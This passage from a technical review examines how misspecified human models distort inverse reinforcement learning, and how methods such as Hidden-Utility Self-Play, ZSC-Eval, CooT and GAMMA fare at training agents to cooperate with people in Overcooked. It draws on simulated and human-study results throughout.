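Steinhardt and Evans also work through the case of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer tries to infer how much she values finishing it. Since delay slightly lowers the reward, a rational person would do the task on the first day or never. But a hyperbolic discounter can keep putting it off, because she always gives more weight to today's effort than to tomorrow's.

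Alice waits until the last day to do the work. By the sixth day, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she values finishing at less than 1. When she does the work, this observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly the original estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

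Wrong assumptions about what a person knows or can do cause similar errors. If someone walks to a closed café, an observer who thinks she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. A cook who hasn't discovered that she can leave items on the counter will seem to dislike doing so.

These models are wrong in obvious ways, but even a nearly correct model can lead us to infer a badly wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that this can happen in tasks with continuous actions, even when the person's behavior is as close to our model as we like in every situation.

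In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She is noisily rational, except that if her reward takes one extreme value, she becomes a billion times more likely to pick a number from a certain interval. The interval is so narrow that she still almost never picks from it, so noisy rationality describes her behaviour very well. But if the one number we observe falls inside the interval, it is overwhelming evidence for the extreme reward, and an observer who assumes ordinary noisy rationality misses that evidence.

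Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the proof of Lemma 5.1 and c is a positive constant. One assumption is that a single reward fits the data best. The other requires people to respond smoothly to rewards. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn her back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this fails.

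Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be too weak to use. If the only mistake is to assume a discount factor of γ when the person's is γ′, they show that the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ − γ′| / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ′) )

In Overcooked, with γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, this is 2 × 6 × 20 × 0.09 / 0.001 = 21,600. By comparison, a policy can diverge from random choice among six actions by at most ln 6, or about 1.8.

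Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In one, ten people steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players often crashed too early because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled behaviour, then made models of varying accuracy by mixing it with near-perfect play in different proportions. The observer located the pad better with models that were closer to the players' behaviour. But the unknown reward was a single number, and the most accurate model was a copy of the players' own policy. An observer would not normally have such a copy for a known reward.

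### When a tiny error reverses a preference

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look for errors in the observer's model of a person that still let the observer infer a reward with the correct optimal policies. They find none when the observer assumes perfect play. Assuming noisy rationality is safer, because the person need not follow its formula exactly, as long as she takes the best action most often in every state and never rules any action out. A myopic person can fail this condition, because the action she takes most often may be a poor one. The result concerns a version of noisy rationality without the entropy bonus, in which the value of an action is calculated assuming perfect play afterwards.

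Neither assumption is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one. Their distance scale runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1.

The 80/20 cook shows how this can happen. Suppose the rules force her to put a tomato in the pot on the step after she picks it up. Picking it up is worth 199.39 to her, putting it in the pot is worth −200, and onions are worth nothing. With γ = 0.99, a tomato is worth 199.39 − 198 = 1.39 overall, which produces the 80/20 split at α = 1.

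An observer who knows about the −200 but assumes γ = 0.98 will infer that picking up a tomato is worth 197.39, since 197.39 − 196 = 1.39. If an AI then plans with this reward and her real discount factor, it calculates the value of a tomato as 197.39 − 198 = −0.61 and brings her onions.

The example depends on two enormous rewards that nearly cancel, which few cooks are likely to have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the observer would have to be sure not to exclude the true one. Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion partly because they assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rules out such cases. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems.

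They also prove that under noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by almost 1, the maximum distance. For example, a cook who values tomatoes 0.01 more than onions picks tomatoes 50.25% of the time, and one who values them 0.01 less picks them 49.75% of the time. It would take well over 100,000 choices to tell these cooks apart reliably. Confusing them would do little harm, however, because neither has a strong preference. Their preferences are opposites on the distance scale because it doesn't measure strength.

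### Mistakes that reveal preferences

If the observer knows a person's bias, the person's mistakes can be useful evidence of what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with planning biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating the chance of good outcomes. The observer knew how each person planned and updated the probabilities of a fixed list of possible rewards. In random environments with ten states, every bias except weighing losses more heavily than gains could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, given the right strength of bias and enough data.

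One of their tests involved a driver who wants to merge between two cars. The observer considered four equally likely preferences, including different weights on speed. Log loss measured the observer's remaining uncertainty, with ln 4 = 1.386 meaning that the observer knew nothing about which preference the driver had. After the observer watched drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was still 1.383, because these drivers all merged in much the same way. With drivers who planned only three steps ahead, it fell to 0.690, about the same as narrowing four possibilities to two. Among these short-sighted drivers, those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, which revealed their preference.

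Shah and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When the rewards were known, their method recovered an average of 92% from noisy people but only 87% from people without noise.

But an observer who gets the bias wrong loses this advantage. When Chan and colleagues modelled people with other biases as noisily rational, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. In one example, a myopic walker heads for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

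A rough model of a person's actual bias may be more useful than a precise model of a bias they don't have. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. Even modelling a myopic person with the wrong formula for myopia helped.

All of these results come from simulations. Chan and colleagues point out that checking them on real people would be hard, because an experimenter can't directly observe a person's true reward. The experimenter could ask people what they want, but would then have to make assumptions about the biases in their answers.

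### How hard is the calculation?

Even an observer with a correct model may be unable to calculate the utilities. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) study this problem for several players who choose perfectly. The observer sees a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players may follow a shared signal and none would gain by ignoring it.

Suppose a light in the kitchen tells two cooks to use onions half the time and tomatoes half the time, and both obey. Let U(x, y) be one cook's utility when she uses x and her partner uses y. Her obedience implies

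U(onion, onion) ≥ U(tomato, onion)
U(tomato, tomato) ≥ U(onion, tomato)

Computers can solve large sets of linear conditions like these efficiently. With many players, a full table of utilities would be too large to write down, but often each player's utility is a sum of a few terms. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that if we know which terms matter, then for most standard families of such games, the time needed to find utilities that explain an equilibrium grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This makes the task easier than finding a Nash equilibrium from known utilities, for which no efficient method is known even with two players.

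The calculation finds utilities that fit the observed behaviour, but these may not be the players' actual utilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the zero utility by requiring the terms to add up to 1. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) proposes choosing, from all the utilities that fit, a central one that is most robust to the observed behaviour.

If we don't know what each player's utility depends on, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient method. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a set of games. The puzzle is to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each letter becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false", and each condition becomes a game in which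 one of its three players is linked to an extra player. The observer must work out which of the three is linked. A linked player has the same preference in every game, so the observer can't explain one game by saying that A prefers "true" and another by saying that A prefers "false". Any consistent explanation therefore solves the puzzle.

This matters less in a kitchen with two cooks, since the difficulty comes from large numbers of players and games. But the result also assumes that everyone chooses perfectly, so it doesn't address how to learn their biases. In some games, imperfect choices make the calculation easier. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) considers leaders and followers, as Bergerault and colleagues do. It reports that similar problems are intractable when the follower is perfectly rational, and gives a provably efficient method for a follower with bounded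 rationality.

### A model trained on ten million choices

More recent work has much better data on how people choose. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, wrote them out as text, and used them to fine-tune Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, with a loss that included only errors in predicting people's choices. The work appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

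Binz and colleagues compared the resulting model, Centaur, with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a 64% probability to the choice a person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
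|---|---|---|---|
| **New people, familiar experiments** | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| **Familiar task with a new story** | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| **Three options instead of two** | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| **Logical reasoning, absent from training** | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also reproduced differences between people. In one task, some people mostly repeat choices that paid off before, others plan ahead using what they know about the task, and many mix the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the task by itself, it produced all three patterns. In this sense, a model can learn a lot about human planning from data, without anyone listing the biases beforehand.

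Critics dispute how much Centaur explains. Binz and colleagues present the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), this claim treats success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that the model works somewhat as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and so is on the way to being a model of behaviour without cognition, and that the same approach could fit any kind of behaviour, human or not.

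One of Centaur's results bears on this last point but doesn't settle it. In a study where people had to predict either human or artificial players, Centaur was right 64% of the time about the humans and 35% about the artificial players, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. This shows that the finished model is specific to people, but the same network might have fitted the artificial players just as well if Binz and colleagues had trained it on them.

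The objection matters even more for preferences. Centaur predicts choices directly, with no separate reward and planner to inspect. In a task with two slot machines, for example, it tries the less familiar machine about as often as people do. People might do this because they enjoy novelty, because they expect the information to be useful later, or because they misjudge the odds. Centaur can predict the choice equally well in each case, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even perfect predictions would not show which explanation is correct.

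A model like Centaur could still help if we added assumptions. When an experiment pays people for their choices, the task description states the payoffs, so the model has learned how people respond to known rewards. This resembles the first stage of Shah and colleagues' method with known rewards. An observer could then watch someone in a new task and look for the payoffs under which the model best predicts her choices. This would reveal her utility only if the people in the original experiments wanted what the experimenters paid them for, and if she plans in the new task as they did in theirs. Centaur's success with new stories and tasks gives some support to the assumption about planning, but none to the assumption about what people wanted, because a participant who was bored, curious or eager to please the experimenter would have left the same kind of record.

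## Do agents trained on sampled utilities cooperate better with people?

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) samples utilities instead of inferring them, so it can work even if nobody can identify a cook's utility or separate it from her planner. But Yu and colleagues had to decide in advance which events people might care about and how strongly, and only tests with unfamiliar partners can show whether they chose well.

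### From random weights to a cooperator

HSP has four steps:

1. Draw 36 hidden utilities by picking a weight for each game event at random from a short list.
2. For each utility, train two policies together. The simulated human maximises the hidden utility, and its counterpart maximises the task reward.
3. Keep 18 of the simulated humans, chosen so that their behaviour varies as much as possible.
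4. Add 18 partners from another method, freeze the whole pool, and train the cooperator with partners drawn from it at random.

The lists for Distant Tomato show roughly which partners end up in the pool. Picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20, and putting one in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. A draw rewards both actions with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so this should be true of about 8 of the 36 partners. Half of the draws give no weight to the score. Half also reward the partner with 10 points for adding an ingredient that makes a soup worthless, so some partners have a reason to ruin soups.

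Training each pair together approximates an equilibrium of the hidden-utility game. The counterpart affects the habits its partner learns. For instance, a partner that loses 10 points for serving a soup can leave that task to a counterpart that has learned to do it. HSP discards the counterparts after training.

To choose 18 varied partners, HSP counts events. Let n_k(i) be the average number of times that event k happens when partner i plays with its counterpart. The difference between partners i and j is

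Σ | n_k(i) − n_k(j) | / max n_k

where the sum runs over the events and max n_k is the highest average for event k among all the partners. Suppose one partner's games average 30 tomatoes picked up, another's average 10, and the highest average is 40. The two partners differ by 0.5 on this event. There are about 9 billion ways to choose 18 partners out of 36, so HSP doesn't compare them all. It starts with one partner and keeps adding whichever makes the chosen set most varied.

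The other 18 partners come from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), a variant of Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) that rewards variety within the pool as well as the game's score. Yu and colleagues took three snapshots of each of six MEP policies, as in FCP. So half of the pool still aims for points, at different levels of skill.

The cooperator then trains with this pool for 100 million steps. Yu and colleagues ran 300 games in parallel because the partners behave so differently from one another that a small sample of games gives a poor estimate of what to improve. With 50 or 100 parallel games, training became unstable, and it broke down in three of the five kitchens.

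HSP assumes that the chosen events cover what people care about, although weighting a few events can't produce every strategy. It also assumes that people pursue their preferences competently, keep the same policy whatever the cooperator does, and reveal enough in one game for the cooperator to respond.

### Tests with simulated partners

Carroll and colleagues had trained models to imitate recorded human play in three onion-only kitchens. Yu and colleagues paired these models with cooperators trained by four methods: FCP, MEP, HSP and Trajectory Diversity (TrajDiv), which trains a pool of partners to take different courses through the game. The table gives scores averaged over the two starting positions.

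| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 243 | 248 | 242 | 259 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |

HSP leads in one kitchen and roughly ties with MEP in the other two. The best earlier published scores with the same models were only 113, 100 and 55. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented FCP, an older method, it more than doubled the previous best score in Asymmetric Advantages. Implementation details therefore mattered more than the hidden utilities in this test. The kitchens also offer only one recipe, which leaves little room for personal preference.

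Yu and colleagues used the same models to test how the make-up of the pool affects the cooperator.

| Partner pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 selected partners and 18 from MEP** | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| **All 36 partners, none from MEP** | 264 | 158 | 97 |
| **All 36 partners and 18 from MEP** | 260 | 139 | 84 |

They conclude that near-duplicate partners harm the cooperator and recommend including some partners from MEP. But the pools in the middle and bottom rows contain the same near-duplicates, and the cooperator in the middle row scored higher in all three kitchens, so near-duplicates alone can't explain the low scores in the bottom row. The effect of the MEP partners is also unclear, because no cooperator was trained with only the 18 selected partners.

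The largest differences appeared with scripted partners, simple programs that each follow a strong preference.

| Kitchen and script | Best of the other methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| **Distant Tomato:** puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| **Distant Tomato:** divides its time between tomatoes and serving | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| **Many Orders:** puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| **Counter Circuit:** leaves dishes on the counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
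| **Coordination Ring:** leaves onions on the counters | 124.0 | 121.2 |

The first script is the program that the onion agent failed with. HSP's cooperator made about 14 soups a game with it, while the other cooperators made about one. HSP's score was the best or within 5 points of the best with each of the ten scripts in the main comparison.

Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts were not copies of HSP's training partners. In Distant Tomato, the average difference in event counts between a script and its nearest neighbour was 1.90, compared with 0.70 for a training partner. But the scripts express preferences that HSP's events can describe, such as liking to put tomatoes in pots. A harder test would be the tidy cook who uses a separate pot for each ingredient, a habit that HSP's events can't describe.

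The cooperators in Distant Tomato also received hand-designed bonuses during training. They earned 10 extra points for fetching a tomato when a partly filled pot held only tomatoes, and 5 for a tomato placement that kept the soup at full value. These bonuses fell only to half strength by the end of training, whereas such bonuses fell to zero in the other kitchens. Yu and colleagues gave bonuses to every method, so the bonuses don't explain HSP's lead. Still, HSP's score of 277.9 may reflect the designers' knowledge of this kitchen as well as the sampled utilities.

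### Sixty volunteers

In the human study, each of the five kitchens had its own group of 12 volunteers. They first played freely with all four agents, without a time limit, and ranked the agents by how much they helped. Then they played 24 games for points, six with each agent. Yu and colleagues slowed the agents by adding seven idle steps before every move, because people in earlier trials disliked a partner so fast that it left them little to do.

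In four kitchens, people clearly preferred HSP's agent to the others. In Coordination Ring, they ranked MEP's agent above it. With only 12 people in a group, at least 10 would have to prefer the same agent in a pair for the result to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. The agreement between four separate groups is therefore better evidence than any one group's result.

The scores show a less consistent advantage. These are averages over the two starting positions.

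| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| **Distant Tomato** | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| **Many Orders** | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

In Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes, teams with HSP's agent averaged 382.5 points, and teams with any other agent averaged at most 323.5. The difference is about three soups a game. The 72 games with each agent came from only 12 people, so the results are not all independent. If we cautiously treat each person's six games as one result, the difference is still about 2.5 standard errors. By the same calculation, HSP's one-soup lead over MEP in Counter Circuit is about 1.9 standard errors.

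Neither gain seems to come from following a person's taste for an ingredient. In Many Orders, HSP's agent picked up 5.6 soups a game from the middle pot, while the other agents picked up 2.0 at most. In Counter Circuit, it was better at passing onions across the middle counter. One possible reason is that HSP's pool contains partners who do only part of the work, such as filling pots without ever serving. To score well with them, an agent has to learn more ways of completing a soup. If so, hidden utilities helped here because they made the partners' behaviour more varied, whether or not real people have similar preferences.

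In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, HSP's agent had the lowest average score with people. Scores in this kitchen varied by roughly 60 to 80 points from game to game, so the 17-point difference between HSP and FCP could be due to chance. When people preferred onions, the two agents scored almost the same, with 340.3 for HSP and 343.7 for FCP.

HSP's agent did behave differently with people who used tomatoes. It added 1.41 tomatoes a game to pots that already held tomatoes, while the other agents added none, and it made fewer wrong placements, 0.21 a game against 0.37 to 0.41. Helping in this way can lower the score, because a person cooking with tomatoes may switch to the better recipe if the agent doesn't adapt to them. Yu and colleagues therefore treat human feedback as the fundamental measure, so the case for HSP in this kitchen depends mostly on the rankings of 12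 people, nearly all of them beginners.

### A benchmark built from similar rewards

Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark, ZSC-Eval, to predict which agents people would do well with, more cheaply than a human study. It creates test partners that each maximise the game's score plus up to three weighted events, such as serving a soup (−20) or picking up an onion (10). The researchers reject any partner that can't deliver a single soup even with a best response. They generate up to 194 candidates for a kitchen and select up to 30.

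ZSC-Eval selects partners who call for different responses, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. For example, a cook who only wants to handle onions and a cook who dislikes serving may both need someone to serve the soup. ZSC-Eval describes the best response to each partner by its event counts, and favours sets of partners with a large *best-response diversity*, the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between the responses. If we scale the event counts of two responses to vectors of length one, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the dot product of the vectors. It is 0 if the responses are identical and 1 if they share no events.

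ZSC-Eval also adjusts for how much a team could have scored. It calculates the cooperator's score with each partner as a percentage of the best response's score, then averages these percentages after removing the highest and lowest quarters. In an invented example, the best response earns 200 points with an easy partner and 60 with an awkward one, so a cooperator that earns 150 and 45 scores 75% with both. Averaging the raw points would give the easy partner far more influence.

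Wang and colleagues tested seven methods in nine versions of Overcooked, with three pool sizes in each. HSP came first in 13 of the 27 comparisons and MEP in 8. All the methods did worse with more skilled partners, and larger pools helped less with those partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, even an agent trained by plain self-play did well, so HSP may have tied with other methods there just because the kitchen is easy.

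Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmark with a study of 145 people, who played in two kitchens and worked with seven agents in each. They report how well different tests predicted the ranking of five of these agents. One of the five, COLE, trains an agent with a growing pool of partners.

| | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring, people** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
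| **Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Counter Circuit, people** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, is 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit. Self-play came last in every test, so only the order of the other four methods is informative. If that order were random, agreement this close in both kitchens would happen about once in 144 tries. The agreement is impressive, but it covers only two kitchens.

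Models that imitate people predicted the human ranking as well as the benchmark did in Coordination Ring, with a correlation of 0.90. They did worse in Counter Circuit, with a correlation of 0.60, because they ranked HSP third when it ranked first with people. The benchmark therefore outperformed these models only in Counter Circuit, largely because it ranked HSP higher there.

#### Does the test favour HSP?

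Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HSP builds its training partners much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, and they based their code on HSP's. Both methods use weighted sums of events, many of them the same, such as picking up onions, picking up dishes and delivering soups. Wang and colleagues also criticise other tests for generating training and test partners by the same method, because this can make the results unreliable. By that standard, ZSC-Eval is a fairer test of MEP or FCP than of HSP.

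The two sets of partners differ in that ZSC-Eval's has larger penalties, limits the number of preferences, includes a small reward or penalty for standing still, and always gives some weight to the score. HSP also doesn't always score highest. In a football game where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, HSP's agent reached 80% of the possible score, compared with 81% for TrajDiv and 78% for both FCP and MEP. These differences are well within the margins of error.

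*CooT* directly checks how much the training and test partners overlap in Coordination Ring, where most of the training partners came from HSP. Across 10,000 random states, the training partners' actions differed more from the test partners' actions than a random policy's did. This rules out near-copies, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds that the test partners are new. A random policy gives some probability to every action, so it can never differ completely from a partner. Two partners could also act differently in many states and still need the same kind of help.

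If the benchmark favours HSP, HSP should do better on it than with people. The human rankings are only weak evidence of this. They differ from the benchmark only in Coordination Ring, where HSP came second with the simulated partners and third with people. But HSP also came second there with the imitation models, which have no connection to event rewards.

### The same partners with a different learner

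The CooT agent also beat HSP with people, but it still uses hidden utilities, since 21 of its training partners come from HSP. Another 15 come from MEP. It differs from HSP in how it learns from these partners. *CooT* records games between each partner and its best response, then trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict what the best response would do next. The network uses records of up to five games with the same partner to make each prediction. With a new person, it starts with no records and collects them as they play.

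The human study included HSP, so this comparison is direct. Its 36 participants played in Coordination Ring. The table lists the human scores beside the scores with simulated partners, which came from ZSC-Eval's procedure. The imitation agent copies the recorded best responses but doesn't see earlier games.

| Agent | Simulated partners | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| **MEP** | 40.3 | 53.0 |
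| **HSP** | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| **CooT** | 38.3 | 63.5 |

HSP had the highest average score with simulated partners and the lowest with people. The simulated result is close to a three-way tie, since HSP's score varied by about 10 points between training runs. Even so, a designer could not have predicted from the simulated test that HSP would come last with people. Of the 36 participants, 5 chose HSP as the best agent and 18 chose CooT. People also rated HSP below MEP for collaboration and adaptivity.

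HSP may have done badly partly because of how it was trained. *CooT* lists 100 parallel games and 10 million training steps for HSP's cooperator, compared with 300 games and 100 million steps in the original work. Yu and colleagues had found that 100 parallel games could make training unstable. MEP's agent had the same settings, but its training partners vary less, so using so few parallel games probably harmed it less.

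The study's design also suited CooT, because playing eight games in a row with the same agent gave CooT time to learn from the earlier ones. But the imitation agent and MEP's agent both scored higher than HSP's, although they couldn't learn from earlier games either.

Across five kitchens with simulated partners, CooT averaged 68.8 points and HSP 56.2. CooT did better even though many of its training partners came from HSP, which suggests that HSP's cooperator doesn't learn all it could from its partners. HSP's shorter training makes the size of this gap uncertain.

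Three human studies include HSP, and they overlap in two kitchens. The table shows its place by average score.

| Study | People in each kitchen | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yu and colleagues** | 12 | 2nd of 4 | 1st of 4 |
| **Wang and colleagues** | 145 | 3rd of 5 | 1st of 5 |
| ***CooT*** | 36 | 4th of 4 | not tested |

A separate and much larger study confirmed HSP's lead in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, MEP scored higher than HSP all three times, though by only about one point in the smallest study. The layouts may explain this. Coordination Ring is a small loop where the main difficulty is not blocking each other, and players have to agree whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise. HSP's events don't include movement, so its sampled utilities give no partner a direct preference for one direction. Counter Circuit is larger and rewards players who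 pass onions over the counter, which involves picking things up and putting them down. HSP's utilities vary more for these actions.

### Styles instead of utilities

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, model how a partner plays without asking what the partner wants. Their method, GAMMA, learns from recorded games, as TALENTS does. It summarises each player's style in 16 numbers, written z. One network, the encoder, estimates z from a recorded game. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and what has happened so far. Training looks for networks that make the following quantity large:

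average of Σ log p(aₜ | z, history) − β × divergence of z from a standard normal distribution

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so a random draw from it should give a plausible player. The cooperator then trains with a newly drawn partner in every game, instead of one from a fixed pool of 36.

GAMMA's decoder uses the history of the game, so it can represent partners that HSP's memoryless policies can't. If the recordings include cooks who give up on tomatoes after two spoiled soups, the model can learn to produce such cooks. Researchers don't have to list events or assume that the players maximise anything.

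But GAMMA learns from example games, so it can blend the styles in its data but may miss a preference that no recorded player showed. Liang and colleagues trained one version on games from CoMeDi, a method that looks for partners with incompatible conventions while discouraging sabotage. In a kitchen with onion and tomato soups, none of CoMeDi's partners had learned to use tomatoes, so GAMMA didn't produce any partners that did. HSP can create a tomato cook without an example, because a designer can put a weight on tomatoes, but it may miss preferences that its designers didn't think of.

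Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games of Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a version with two recipes. For each source of partners, the table compares training on the partners directly with training on GAMMA's model of them.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
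| **FCP** | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| **CoMeDi** | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| **MEP** | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| **Human games** | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| **MEP and human games** | not tested | 91.1 | not tested | 93.1 |

GAMMA improved all three simulated pools, although its gain over MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. With human games alone, it helped in one kitchen and scored lower in the other, though the drop was also not significant. The version in the last row did best in both kitchens. It learned first from MEP's games and then from a few human games, and it drew new partners from around the average style of the human players.

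In Multi-strategy Counter, a cooperator trained with a simple imitation of human players scored 85.3, well above the direct versions of FCP, CoMeDi and MEP and not significantly below the best GAMMA agent. The imitation was based on a few dozen recorded games at most. HSP appeals partly because it needs no human data, so it would be useful to know whether training with sampled utilities can work as well as training with this kind of imitation in a kitchen where players' preferences matter.

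Liang and colleagues built their code on HSP but didn't include it in their comparison. MEP appears in both the HSP and GAMMA studies, but it isn't a reliable basis for comparing their results. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 15% more than MEP with Yu and colleagues' volunteers, and the best GAMMA agent scored 20% more than MEP in its own study. However, the games differed in length, the two teams trained MEP separately, and most of the GAMMA study's participants had some experience of video games, while Yu and colleagues' volunteers were mostly beginners. HSP also doesn't always beat MEP, and scored 24% less in another kitchen in the CooT study.

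Another approach is to vary the kitchen. Jha and colleagues (2025), cited in *CooT*, train agents across large sets of automatically generated environments to encourage cooperative habits that carry over to new partners and tasks. Zhang and colleagues vary both environments and partners, but they didn't include HSP in their human study, so we can't tell from their results whether a cooperator learns more from unfamiliar kitchens or from partners with unfamiliar preferences.
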